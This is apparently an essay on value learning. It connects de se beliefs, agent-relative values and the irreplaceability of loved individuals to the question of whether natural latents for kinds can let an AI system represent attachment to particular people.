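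A change in Perry's beliefs seems to explain why he stopped, but it is hard to say what he came to believe without using "I". He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains his behaviour only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains the indexical. Any other description of him raises the same problem.

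A de re belief is not enough either. Suppose Perry had seen himself in mirrors at the ends of the counter without recognising who it was. He could have pointed and said "He is making a mess", expressing a true de re belief about himself. But he would have sped up to catch the man in the mirror instead of stopping.

The same gap can occur in Ana's case. If she reads an anonymous hospital file that lists Zoe as the daughter of patient 12, she can believe everything in it and still not know whom to cheer for until she thinks "I am patient 12".

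Time works in the same way. Perry describes a professor who believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only after coming to believe that it starts now. The appropriate response is to prepare before noon, go at noon and apologise afterwards, although the professor believes throughout that the meeting starts at noon.

Perry concluded that we should distinguish what a person believes from the state by which they believe it. Considerate shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But each believes something about a different person. The state resembles Kaplan's character, and what each shopper believes resembles content. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the "I" state.

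### Desires over centred worlds

Lewis responded to the same cases by proposing that what a person believes or wants is a property. To believe that one is making a mess is to ascribe the property of making a mess to oneself, and to want to be healthy is to want to have the property of being healthy.

Any such property corresponds to a set of centred worlds, an idea Lewis credits to W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a cat who is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a possible world contains one cat on a roof and another, exactly like it, in a dog's jaws, we can't say whether Quine's cat wants or fears that world until we add a centre. The cat wants the worlds centred on a cat safely on a roof and fears those centred on a cat in a dog's jaws.

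Perry had considered a similar proposal, on which "I am making a mess" expresses something true or false relative to a person and a time. He objected that another shopper could believe it was true relative to Perry without gaining any reason to stop. Lewis's version avoids the objection because believing always means ascribing the property to oneself.

Ordinary beliefs and desires still fit. Wanting the best singer to win becomes wanting to live in a world where the best singer wins, and living in such a world is a property that either everyone in a given world has or no one does. Lewis therefore holds that de se attitudes include de dicto ones as a special case. Some desires concern only the time. Lewis looked forward to sitting by the fire once he had finished the year's graduate admissions. When that evening came, he would be pleased that the work was over. This is different from being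 pleased that it ended on a Wednesday, a fact he had known for some time.

Little in decision theory has to change. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, so the utility function becomes u(w, t, i). A utility function over the state of the world alone, like the one in *The Pointers Problem*, does not depend on i. Lewis illustrates the difference with an amnesiac who knows only that he is in one of two libraries. Another amnesiac is lost in the other. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Harvard's Widener Library. In a world where both men go downstairs, the man at Stanford gets out and the man at Widener doesn't. Both outcomes occur in the same world, so a utility function over worlds cannot give them different values.

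Perry and Lewis therefore describe Ana and Ben differently when each wants "my daughter" to win. For Lewis, each wants the same property for themselves, that of having a daughter who wins. On Perry's approach, they are in the same kind of state but want different outcomes. Lewis thought Perry's scheme would work as well as his own but was needlessly complicated. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, Robert Stalnaker instead uses centred worlds to describe a person's state of mind but keeps ordinary, uncentred propositions as its contents.

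Some details are still disputed. The usual definition of a centre as a time and an individual comes from later writers. Lewis himself suggested pairing a world with one of its inhabitants, and he counted a stage of a person's life as an inhabitant. In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) argues that the standard conception has problems and was never Lewis's. Daniel Nolan raised a difficulty about selfless desires in 2006. Someone might sincerely prefer that a disaster had never happened, even if that meant never having been born. This is hard to describe as wanting to have a property, since in the preferred world that person would not exist to have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) lists Jason Turner and Neil Feit among those who have defended Lewis's theory against Nolan.

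### The sceptics

Some philosophers think Perry's and Lewis's examples prove much less than most readers have assumed. Andreas Stokke distinguishes two claims that these sceptics dispute. The first, which he calls essentialism, is that intentional action requires de se thoughts. The second, exceptionalism, is that de se thoughts require a departure from orthodox theories of belief and desire.

The case against exceptionalism is that Perry's story is an instance of a much older problem, known as Frege's puzzle after Gottlob Frege. Swapping one name for another name of the same person can turn a true report of someone's beliefs into a false one. Lois Lane, for example, believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the supermarket story with Superman in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). A shopper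 wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess, but keeps walking past Superman. On learning that they are the same man, the shopper stops searching and speaks to Superman. The new belief explains the change in behaviour, and the explanation fails if "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". Yet nobody concludes that "Superman" is an essential kind of word. Ofra Magidor argues along similar lines in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). These sceptics conclude that any theory of belief that can explain the Superman case can also explain beliefs expressed with "I".

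Cappelen and Dever argue against essentialism by describing actions whose explanation never mentions the agent. Their example in a 2017 review of José Bermúdez's *Understanding 'I'* is close to Ana's situation. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that closing the door will make her safe. He doesn't want her to be hurt, so he closes it. Nora is his daughter, but he doesn't have to think of her as his daughter, or think of himself at all. If this is right, a de re desire about a child can be enough to move a parent to act.

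They also need to explain why people with the same wishes act differently. They answer that each person has an inventory of actions they can perform. An intention leads to behaviour when it matches an item in the inventory, and the person need not represent the match or know about it. If Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike and his friend may both want Mike to drop and roll, but only Mike can do it directly.

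Bermúdez replies that explanations without "I" always leave something out. Suppose François believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking under the table would save François. If he also believes that he is not François, he will not duck. Bermúdez infers that a complete explanation must include a first-person thought. Cappelen and Dever answer that explanations of action assume normal conditions. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes it contains water. She wouldn't pick it up if she believed that this would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but nobody thinks a complete explanation must mention her lack of that belief. They regard confusion about who one is as another abnormal condition. This seems a fair answer to Bermúdez's argument as he states it, though it doesn't show that people in normal conditions manage without first-person thoughts.

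Tomis Kapitan, reviewing *The Inessential Indexical* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepts that many actions need no first-person thought but objects that the book does not discuss deliberation. When Margo decides to play tennis, she seems to intend her own playing. She could want Saul Kripke to release his unpublished papers and try to make that happen, but she couldn't intend to perform his act of releasing them. If intending always involves this reference to oneself, then the explanation of Herman's action is incomplete as soon as he has to deliberate about what to do.

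In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Dilip Ninan grants the sceptics that the messy shopper is just a Frege case, but gives a different argument for exceptionalism. It combines two assumptions found in most theories of belief and desire. The first is that if two people agree about how things are and how they would like them to be, they have the same beliefs and desires. The second is that people with the same beliefs and desires will act in the same way, other things being equal.

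Now suppose that a bear is chasing Ninan while a companion looks on. They agree about everything in the situation, including that the bear is chasing Ninan and not the companion, and that it will maul Ninan unless he curls up into a ball. They both want him not to be mauled. By the first assumption they have the same relevant beliefs and desires, and by the second they should both curl up. But Ninan curls up and the companion calls for help, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

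Cappelen and Dever can reply that other things are not equal, because the companion cannot perform the action *that Ninan curls up*. Ninan answers that curling up is also something both hikers can do. He argues that the conflict does not arise for beliefs like those about Superman, because we would expect two onlookers who agreed on all the relevant facts about Superman, and on what they wanted, to act the same way unless their beliefs about themselves differed. The example also avoids mistaken identity, since both hikers know who they are. For these reasons it is a stronger case than Perry's original.

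A sceptic can keep ordinary contents by allowing a person's actions to depend on who they are as well as on what they believe and want. According to *The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017), the orthodox side must give up one of two traditional assumptions about the contents that explain action: that people can always share them, or that each is either true for everyone or false for everyone.

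Stephan Torre and Clas Weber argue in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve a Frege case but not a de se one. The shopper in the Superman story only needs to learn a fact about Superman, whereas Lewis's two gods know every objective fact about their world and still don't know which god they are. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally intended. Daniel Morgan (2023) compares the sceptics' position to the point that mammals native to Wyoming or France are not a natural kind, because the important features they have in common are shared by all mammals. The sceptics likewise say that the important features first-person thoughts have in common are shared by all thoughts.

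The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that self-locating beliefs may still be special even if the sceptics are right about theories of propositions. It adds that human beings may be unable to act without such beliefs, even if some possible agent could. It also gives an example about desire that resembles Ana and Ben. One person wants to lead and another wants to follow. Both favour exactly the same worlds, those in which the first leads and the second follows, yet their preferences differ and lead them to behave differently.

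The sceptics can describe Ana's wish without the word "my", as the wish that Ana's daughter win. They can also use the pattern "x wants x's daughter to win" to describe what she and Ben have in common. But the pattern alone does not specify which girl should win, because it does not identify x.

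## Agent-relative values and attachment to individuals

Moral philosophers call the pattern "x wants x's daughter to win" agent-relativity. Thomas Nagel distinguished "subjective" from "objective" reasons in 1970. Derek Parfit renamed them "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984, and Nagel later adopted Parfit's terms.

Nagel's test looks at the general principle behind a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of someone who has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two different principles could lie behind this, where p stands for any person:

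- Each person p has a reason to do whatever would make somebody happy.
- Each person p has a reason to do whatever would make a friend of p happy.

Under the first principle, the friendship is incidental, and calling a stranger who would enjoy the call as much would be just as good. In the second, p appears again in the description of who is to be made happy. Nagel called this a free agent-variable, and its presence makes the reason agent-relative. On Parfit's more intuitive test, a theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative otherwise.

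A reason isn't agent-relative just because it depends on what the agent is able to do. Parfit pointed out that every reason depends on this. If Ana can swim and Ben can't, only Ana has reason to dive in after a drowning child, but they still share the aim that the child should live.

### One rule and two rankings

An agent-neutral value can be written as a function U(world). An agent-relative value also needs the holder as an input, giving U(world, holder). The second function is a utility function over centred worlds with the time left out.

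Leave aside the hospital's letter, and suppose that Mia is Ana's daughter and Zoe is Ben's. Both parents accept the rule that each parent should favour their own child. A simple version of it counts the children who are safe and gives the holder's own children two extra points each:

U(w, h) = (children safe in w) + 2 × (h's own children safe in w)

Now both girls fall ill, and the village has one dose of medicine. Counting only these two children, the values are as follows.

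| Outcome | U(w, Ana) | U(w, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Only Mia recovers | 3 | 1 |
| Only Zoe recovers | 1 | 3 |

Ana and Ben have the same function, but they disagree because each uses a different person as its second argument. A function of the world alone could not match both columns, because it would have to rank each outcome above the other.

This rule differs from the neutral aim that as many parents as possible should look after their own children, though the two are easy to confuse. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) describes a case where they conflict. A snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two other children. Kimbo has one dose of antivenom, and his daughter needs all of it, while each of the others needs half. If he wanted as many parents as possible to save their own children, he would give the dose to the other parents. Many people think he ought to save his daughter. The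 formula above gives the same answer, because for Kimbo her survival scores 3 points and the survival of the other two scores only 2. For a parent of one of those two, the same outcomes score 1 and 4.

Hammerton makes a small repair to Parfit's test. "Everyone should be honest" seems to give Ana and Ben a common aim, but we could also read it as giving Ana the aim that Ana ensures everyone's honesty and Ben the aim that Ben does. Any neutral rule allows a reading like this, so Hammerton defines an agent-relative rule as one that has no reading on which everyone has the same aim.

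### Indexical words, selfishness and names

Agent-relativity doesn't depend on indexical words. "Each parent should favour that parent's own child" contains no "I" or "my" but is agent-relative. Conversely, when Ana says "I hope the flood misses our village", she may want only what any kind outsider would want.

Philip Pettit proposed that a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this depends on what reasons are. Suppose reasons are facts, and Ana's reason for buying medicine is that it will cure her daughter, Mia. This may be the same fact as that it will cure Mia, which anyone can state using her name. The reference back to Ana then appears only in the principle that makes this fact a reason for her. An AI system could correctly record each of Ana's reasons as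 a fact about Mia and still miss that principle.

Selfishness is only one form of agent-relativity. Egoism is agent-relative because it gives each person the aim of promoting their own welfare, but a parent's willingness to go hungry for a child is agent-relative too. Hammerton distinguishes what is good for a person from what is good relative to that person. In his example, a murderer will kill Azra and someone else unless Azra kills a random innocent person. Killing would be better for Azra because she would survive, but it could be worse relative to her if each person has a special responsibility not to kill.

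Naming an individual is a separate matter again. Philosophers call a principle general if it contains no proper names or other rigid designators, and the encyclopedia's entry notes that this distinction cuts across agent-relativity. All four combinations are possible:

| | Agent-neutral | Agent-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **No individual named** | Children should be safe | Each parent should keep their own child safe |
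| **An individual named** | Mia should be safe | Each villager should personally be kind to Mia |

"Mia's welfare matters" therefore names a particular girl but can still give everyone in the village the same aim. An AI system can represent it with a variable for Mia, without a place for the person who holds the value. To represent "each parent should keep their own child safe", the system does need a place for the holder, but it doesn't need a variable for any particular named person. Finding a natural latent for Mia would help only with the values in the bottom row.

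### Rewriting agent-relative values as rankings

Under standard consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. This seems to leave no room for agent-relative values. Some philosophers reply that any plausible moral theory can be "consequentialized", or rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to do this, which is to rank, for every choice, the outcomes of the acts the theory permits above those of the acts it forbids. An act counts as part of its own outcome, so breaking a promise can make the outcome worse even if nothing bad follows from it.

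With a single ranking for everyone, this procedure breaks down. Mark Schroeder showed why with an example that Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, retells. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing someone, but only by killing someone himself. Suppose that none of them should kill even then, and that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse. Then:

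1. The outcome where Jens and Franz kill is better than the one where only Hans kills, because Hans should not kill.
2. The outcome where only Hans kills is better than the one where Hans and Franz kill, because it contains one killing fewer.
3. The outcome where Hans and Franz kill is better than the one where only Jens kills, because Jens should not kill.
4. The outcome where only Jens kills is better than the one where Jens and Franz kill, because it contains one killing fewer.

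Together these steps make the outcome where Jens and Franz kill better than itself. The usual solution is to give each man his own ranking. Step 1 then holds only in Hans's ranking and step 3 only in Jens's, so the steps no longer form a circle. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* notes that this approach may have to make value relative to times as well as agents.

The rewriting therefore works for one holder at a time, because once we fix the holder as Ana, U(w, Ana) is an ordinary function of the world. But an AI system that stored only this function would have Ana's ranking without the rule that produced it, so it could not work out Ben's ranking.

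*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) proves that agent-relative theories cannot be rewritten as the maximisation of exactly one good. Brown first considers rankings of worlds, which fail for the reason the medicine table shows. He then tries a single ranking of centred worlds, which puts "Mia recovers, from Ana's position" and "Zoe recovers, from Ben's position" on one list. But too many such lists fit the same choices, because Ana chooses only between outcomes from her own position, and Ben only between outcomes from his. Adding 100 to every number in Ben's column changes neither person's choices, but it puts all of Ben's outcomes above all of Ana's.

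Brown concludes that agent-relative views are coherent but recommend many goods, one for each person. So the shared rule determines what Ana and Ben should each do, but not who should get the medicine if someone serving both parents has to decide. That person also needs to judge how to weigh one parent's ranking against the other's.

Some theories cannot be rewritten as a fixed ranking of outcomes with an instruction to choose the best, for reasons unrelated to the holder. One of Brown's examples is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the welfare of the best one. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the rule permits the 100 and forbids the 80. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the rule permits both the 100 and the 80. Choosing the best outcome on a fixed ranking cannot give both results.

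Howard argues that the first-person point of view can go into the outcomes, so value itself need not be relative to the agent. On his account, "I kill" and "Hans kills" are different outcomes for Hans, even though the same event would make both true. Similarly, Lois Lane can rationally prefer that Superman rather than Clark Kent answers her call. Only Hans can entertain his own "I kill" outcome. Everyone can then use one standard, on which killings presented in this first-person way are especially bad, and the contradiction disappears because steps 1 and 2 no longer concern the same outcome. U then needs no second input, but its inputs differ from one holder to the next, and a list of third-person facts about the village would not contain them.

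Critics also doubt that "better relative to Ana" means anything. Schroeder argues that people have no ordinary grasp of the phrase, so it can't inherit the appeal of the idea that one may always do what is best. A common reply is that it means what Ana has most reason to prefer. James Dreier finds it quite plausible that he should prefer his own children's safety to that of someone else's children, and that the other parent should prefer the reverse. This dispute matters for whether consequentialism is the right theory of morality, but much less for representing what Ana wants, which requires only her preferences and a record that they are hers.

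### Why another child would not do

Agent-relativity doesn't explain why Ana would refuse to exchange Mia for someone else. The formula above counts how many of the holder's children are safe. If Mia vanished and Ana gained another healthy daughter, the total would stay the same. A king who wants an heir may have this kind of agent-relative value and be content with any son.

Harry Frankfurt contrasts love with charity. For someone who wants to help the sick, any sick person will do, but a person who loves someone can't accept a substitute and may not even understand the offer. This raises a puzzle about reasons. If Ana loves Mia for her courage and her jokes, an equally brave and funny girl should do just as well, and a braver and funnier one should be better. If she loves Mia for no reason at all, it seems arbitrary that she loves Mia rather than another girl. The Stanford Encyclopedia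 of Philosophy's *Notes to Love* describes the issue as whether love is justified only by the beloved's being a certain type of person, which would make her replaceable, or also by her being this particular person.

David Velleman's answer draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Things with a price have equivalents, but a person has dignity, and anyone who properly appreciates this value sees that it doesn't permit comparison or exchange. Loving Mia means responding to that value in her, but Zoe has the same dignity. Velleman accepts that anyone is eligible for love and thinks circumstance determines which people we come to love. On his account, then, Mia's value doesn't explain why Ana loves her more than she loves Zoe.

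Niko Kolodny argues that Ana's reason for loving Mia is their relationship. Ana is Mia's mother and has brought her up for five years, and a girl with identical qualities who arrived this morning would not share that history. This explains why Ben has no reason to love Mia as Ana does. However, other relationships can be just as valuable, so a critic can ask why Ana shouldn't exchange this one for one of them.

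Frankfurt denies that love has to be a response to value. On his view, Mia is valuable to Ana because Ana loves her. This makes the particular girl central from the start, but it gives no reason for loving her or anyone else. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* argues that three prominent explanations of irreplaceability fall short, partly because they neglect its moral side, and proposes an account based on desire instead.

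These accounts disagree about why Mia is irreplaceable, and so about what would have to stay the same for Ana's attachment to make sense. Velleman's account requires that Mia be a person, Kolodny's that she and Ana share a past, and Frankfurt's only that she be the same individual. An AI system couldn't determine which account explains Ana's refusals just from the fact that she would refuse every exchange.

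Robert Kraut compared love to a proper name as Kripke understood it, since both stay fixed on one person whatever that person turns out to be like. Amélie Rorty objected that people are really concerned with constancy, or whether love lasts as the beloved changes. Grau, in *Love and History*, argues that Rorty misunderstood the analogy and that irreplaceability is a separate concern. If Mia grew up to be cruel, Ana might stop loving her, but it wouldn't follow that a kinder girl could have taken Mia's place earlier. Mia's qualities can affect how long the attachment lasts without being what Ana is attached to.

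### Cohen on things and the value they bear

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) extends the point beyond love, defending a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose someone offers to demolish a village's old bridge and build a slightly more beautiful one. A person who cares only about the amount of beauty should accept, but someone who values the bridge itself has a reason to refuse. Cohen doesn't hold that this reason is always decisive.

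He argues against the idea that things matter only as containers of value. In a passage quoted by Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he complains that utilitarianism makes the bearers of value "in a deep sense, dispensable". He starts from the premise that anything with intrinsic value is worth cherishing. Cherishing something partly means having a reason to regret losing it, so someone who would destroy it without regret for any small gain doesn't cherish it.

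Cohen distinguishes particular value from personal value. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a thing has particular value as the particular valuable thing that it is. It has personal value because of its special relation to someone. An old bridge can have particular value for visitors who have no connection with it, and personal value for the couple who met on it.

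Particular value alone doesn't give Ana a reason to favour Mia over Zoe. Philosophy, et cetera points out that someone with Cohen's bias could still try to preserve as much existing value as possible. Such a person could sacrifice one existing child to save two others, and would object only to sacrificing a child to make room for new and better ones. Both girls already exist, so particular value protects each of them from being replaced by a newcomer, but Ana's preference between them has to come from personal value, which is agent-relative.

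### The impartialist reply

An impartialist can accept all of these attachments and justify them by general goods. Children do better when each has someone devoted to them in particular, and parents know their own children's needs best. Peter Railton argued that a good consequentialist might therefore cultivate deep attachments and act on them without first calculating the consequences. On this view, Ana's devotion to Mia is right only because of goods that any child could enjoy.

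Bernard Williams thought this kind of justification misdescribed love. If a man sees his wife and a stranger drowning, and saves his wife because she is his wife and morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Railton's view partly avoids the objection because it doesn't require the man to have the extra thought at the time, but it still implies that the reason in that thought is what makes his action right.

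A painless overnight treatment could, hypothetically, attach Ana to Zoe and Ben to Mia, with each girl moving house and receiving exactly as much love as before. The general goods would be unchanged, but Ana would refuse the treatment. An impartialist can say that her refusal is what we should expect from a useful attachment, and gives no further reason against the treatment. Someone who sides with Frankfurt or Kolodny will say that she would be right to refuse. Both sides can agree that what she now wants concerns Mia. An AI system that adopted the impartialist's justification in place of Ana's value would have no reason not to offer the treatment.

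### The copying machine

Whether people value individuals over their qualities is partly an empirical question. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested it on children aged three to six in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). Each child came with an "attachment object" or, if they had none, a toy they liked. The Independent (Bangladesh) reports that an attachment object had to be something the child regularly slept with and had owned for at least a third of their life.

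Experimenters showed children a machine that seemed to copy objects. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, it was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put the replicas in. After the machine seemed to copy a child's own toy, the child could choose which of the two to take home.

According to popular summaries of the study, four of the 22 children with attachment objects (18%) refused to let the machine copy them, though the university's own account puts the refusals at a quarter. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) reports that 13 of the remaining 18 rejected the copy, and Maqio's *A child's attachment to a favourite toy* reports that five chose it. The children in the comparison group let the machine copy their toys, and almost two-thirds chose the copy. On these counts, 17 of the 22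 attached children either refused the copying or kept the original, against a little over a third of the others. This is a large difference, though the samples are small.

The children might have distrusted the machine only because something precious was at stake, but a second study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Hood and Bloom showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and told them it was special, either because it was made of silver or because it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, so they seem to have believed that the machine could reproduce valuable material. But they thought the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy.

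Hood and Bloom conclude that young children become attached to individuals independently of any properties they can perceive. They suggest that children believe in an invisible "essence" that the machine can't copy. But this explanation doesn't settle which side of Cohen's distinction the attachment falls on, because a child who wants the original blanket for its essence may still value it for a quality it bears, although a hidden one. The goblet raises a similar doubt, because many goblets could have belonged to the Queen. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to offer a substitute with the same hidden quality or the same sort of history, and see whether children still refused it.

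Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom report a related result for living things in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* They showed children aged five and six a machine that seemed to copy a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories of events, so they didn't regard even a physically similar hamster as the same in every respect. The study tested what children believed about the duplicate, but not which hamster they would rather keep.

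The preference for originals varies between cultures. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared adults in the United States and India, using objects such as a painting and a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy. American respondents placed more value on the authenticity of objects connected with a particular person, but the two groups valued authentic objects such as a moon rock about equally. Some Indian respondents might not have known or cared about Kennedy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 315 American and 294 Indian adults, who imagined a sweater belonging to their favourite living celebrity, and still found the difference.

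That follow-up is more relevant to the Queen's goblet than to the blankets, since the sweater didn't belong to the respondents. Attachment to objects also varies across cultures. *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* reports that up to 60% of children in Western countries have an attachment object, and that the rates are significantly lower where young children spend most of the day and night close to their mothers. One hypothesis is that the object stands in for the mother when she is away. If so, children who never need a special blanket may still be attached to a particular individual, but that individual is a person, which makes it harder for an experimenter to pretend to make a copy.

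## What a latent for a kind says about its members

To respect Ana's refusal to exchange Mia, an AI system needs a way to represent Mia. The obvious starting point is her kind, "child", because the natural latent framework handles such concepts best. Wentworth and Lorell have built two models of word meaning from natural latents. One is based on what many objects have in common, and the other on what the parts of a single object have in common.

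### Latents across objects and across features

In the first model, each observable is a whole object. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the mai tai, a rum cocktail. Each mai tai gets one variable, which covers its entire physical make-up, including details that nobody will ever know. Mai tais share general properties, such as a chemical composition that varies only within a certain range. Someone could estimate these properties by studying one or a few mai tais intensively, and someone who knew all the properties would learn almost nothing about one mai tai by examining another. The properties are therefore an approximate natural latent across the drinks. Most collections of objects have no such latent, so a mind could discover the category by searching for collections that do.

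*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies this to a bar with eight drinks. One latent is natural over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8. Drinks in different groups share no information. Only one division of the drinks has this structure, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. If such a division exists, the customer and the bartender will both find it.

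In the second model, the observables are features of one object. Any small patch of a car's bodywork reveals the car's colour, and a small sample from any of many different parts of a tree is enough to sequence its genome. The colour is a latent over the parts of that car, and the genome over the parts of that tree.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two models are not equivalent in general, so they can't both be a complete account of nouns. In a car park, for example, every panel of a red car is red, so colour is a latent over that car's panels, but the next car is blue, so the cars don't share a colour. Conversely, examining any whole car would reveal how its engine works, but examining a door panel would not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that latents across objects suit nouns and latents across features suit adjectives.

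Adjectives need a further step. The redness of Mia's coat is a latent over patches of the coat, and the redness of an apple is a latent over patches of the apple. These are separate variables over separate data, and nothing so far makes them the same property. Wentworth and Lorell have two tentative proposals for getting from these to redness in general:

- Build an imaginary mixed object, which has the coat's features with some probability and the apple's features otherwise. If a latent stays natural over the mixture whatever the probability, it is also natural over each object, and "red" can name one of its values.
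- Look directly for features of many different objects that all share one latent.

They don't yet know which proposal is right. They also expect adjectives to translate less reliably than nouns, because properties such as colour and taste depend heavily on human senses.

### How clustering avoids a circle

If the general properties of dogs define "dog", a mind seems to need the properties to tell which things are dogs, and the dogs to work out the properties. Wentworth's answer is that ordinary clustering algorithms solve problems of this form all the time. They alternate between two equations:

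membership = f(data, cluster descriptions)

cluster descriptions = g(data, membership)

Suppose an algorithm has to sort six villagers into two groups by height. They are 98, 103, 108, 164, 170 and 176 cm tall. It starts with guesses of 100 and 110 cm for the groups' average heights, and puts each villager in the group with the nearer average. The 108 cm villager joins the tall group, and the averages become 100.5 and 154.5 cm. On the next pass, this villager moves to the short group, the averages become 103 and 170 cm, and further passes change nothing. The algorithm has separated the children from the adults without having either concept. Other starting guesses can lead to other answers, but usually only a few answers are stable.

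Wentworth and Lorell ran a more sophisticated algorithm twice, from different starting points, on a standard dataset of about 150 irises. Each run's cluster labels had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other.

A critic objected that clustering just moves the circularity to the choice of measurements, since only someone who already knew about dogs would think of comparing fur or genomes. Wentworth agrees that choosing measurements is a separate problem, but he expects the choice to matter little for a concept like "dog", because fur, faces, barks and genomes all lead to much the same cluster.

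### Why a kind's latent cannot single out a member

Let X₁, …, Xₙ stand for everything there is to observe about each of n children, and let Λ be an exact natural latent across them. The redundancy condition of Wentworth and Lorell then requires

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

So Λ has a single value, and it can be computed from any child's data. Suppose the AI system has a register of all n children's data and must identify a child drawn at random. If it receives the child's full data, and no two entries in the register are alike, it can look the child up, which gives it log₂ n bits of information. If it receives only the value of Λ computed from those data, it gains no information about which child was drawn, because every other child's data would have given the same value.

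By mediation, the children's data are independent given Λ, so studying the other children can't reveal anything more about Mia. Since Λ is a function of her data, the information in those data divides exactly into two parts:

H(X_Mia) = H(Λ) + H(X_Mia | Λ)

The first part is common to all the children. The second is hers alone and includes her face, her jokes and any danger that threatens only her. In the terms that *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* uses for drinks, Λ is the "signal", and everything that distinguishes Mia from Zoe is "noise".

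Approximation changes little. If each child's data determine Λ only to within ε bits, then Λ contains at most ε bits about any fact concerning Mia that is independent of Zoe's data. Nor does it matter much if one member is not enough to determine the latent. Some dogs have three legs, for example, so Wentworth and Lorell sometimes use large random groups of dogs as the observables. The latent still can't single out Fido, because a group without him also determines it.

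The missing information can be measured in bits. A fact that is true of a fraction p of a population supplies −log₂ p bits towards identifying one member. EFF, a digital rights organisation, calculated that identifying one person took 32.6 bits in 2007, when there were 6.625 billion people. With about 8.2 billion people today, it takes about 33. "Human" is true of everyone, so it supplies 0 bits. Narrower kinds supply some information, but rarely enough to identify one member. If 60 of the village's 500 people are children, "child" supplies about 3 of the 9 bits needed to find Mia.

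The customer in the bar who points at someone else's glass and says "one of those" doesn't need the missing bits, because they are asking for a different glass with the same signal and new noise. But if Ana points across the playground and says "that one", she won't accept a different child with the same signal.

### Building an individual out of many latents

A defender of the framework can reply that kinds are only the first layer, and that a combination of general properties can describe an individual. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* cites Latanya Sweeney's finding, based on 1990 census data, that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. One of EFF's examples, a ZIP code in Louisville with 452 residents, shows how this is possible. About 226 of them are women. If their ages range up to 80, each could have been born on any of about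 29,000 days, so most have a date of birth that none of the others share. Sophos' *You're special after all* (2019) reports a later study's estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

The translation guarantee can also cover descriptions like these. If each property is a natural latent that the AI system can translate, then the system can translate the whole combination, with a total error no greater than the sum of the separate errors. The theorem can therefore apply to a description that in fact fits only Mia.

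However, such a description applies to whoever fits it, so a wish that uses it is de dicto. If the system had the wrong date of birth for Mia, it would look after another girl or nobody. The system also can't be sure that only one person fits. Hayes (2014) reports in *Uniquely Me!* that nobody can prove a combination of attributes unique without a perfect register of the population.

The attributes aren't entirely general either. A ZIP code refers to a particular place, and a date is counted from a particular event, so these descriptions identify one person partly by referring to other particular things. Using Mia's own features, such as her eye colour, doesn't avoid the problem, because in the second model a latent over features belongs to an object that the agent has already picked out.

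In another version of the reply, individuals have latents of their own, like the toddler's ball in *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*. The argument above doesn't rule this out, because it used one observable for each child. If the observables are instead many sightings of Mia, what they have in common can be specific to her.

A hierarchy could contain both kinds and individuals. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, sketches a procedure that forms a factor for every subset of a set of variables, containing the information that all variables in the subset share and no others have. In one example, the factors range from what animal something is down to the details of one specific animal. Combining a factor with all those above it restores the full description. With one variable for each child, Mia's description would combine the factors for "human", "child"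 and so on with a remainder that no other variable contains. That remainder can't be redundant across children, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be translated.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls natural latents "a foundational tool" for building "more expressive structures", and predicts that most everyday concepts will need several latents that meet different conditions. The first item in its list of things its author cares about is "my friends", a phrase that contains an indexical and refers to particular people.

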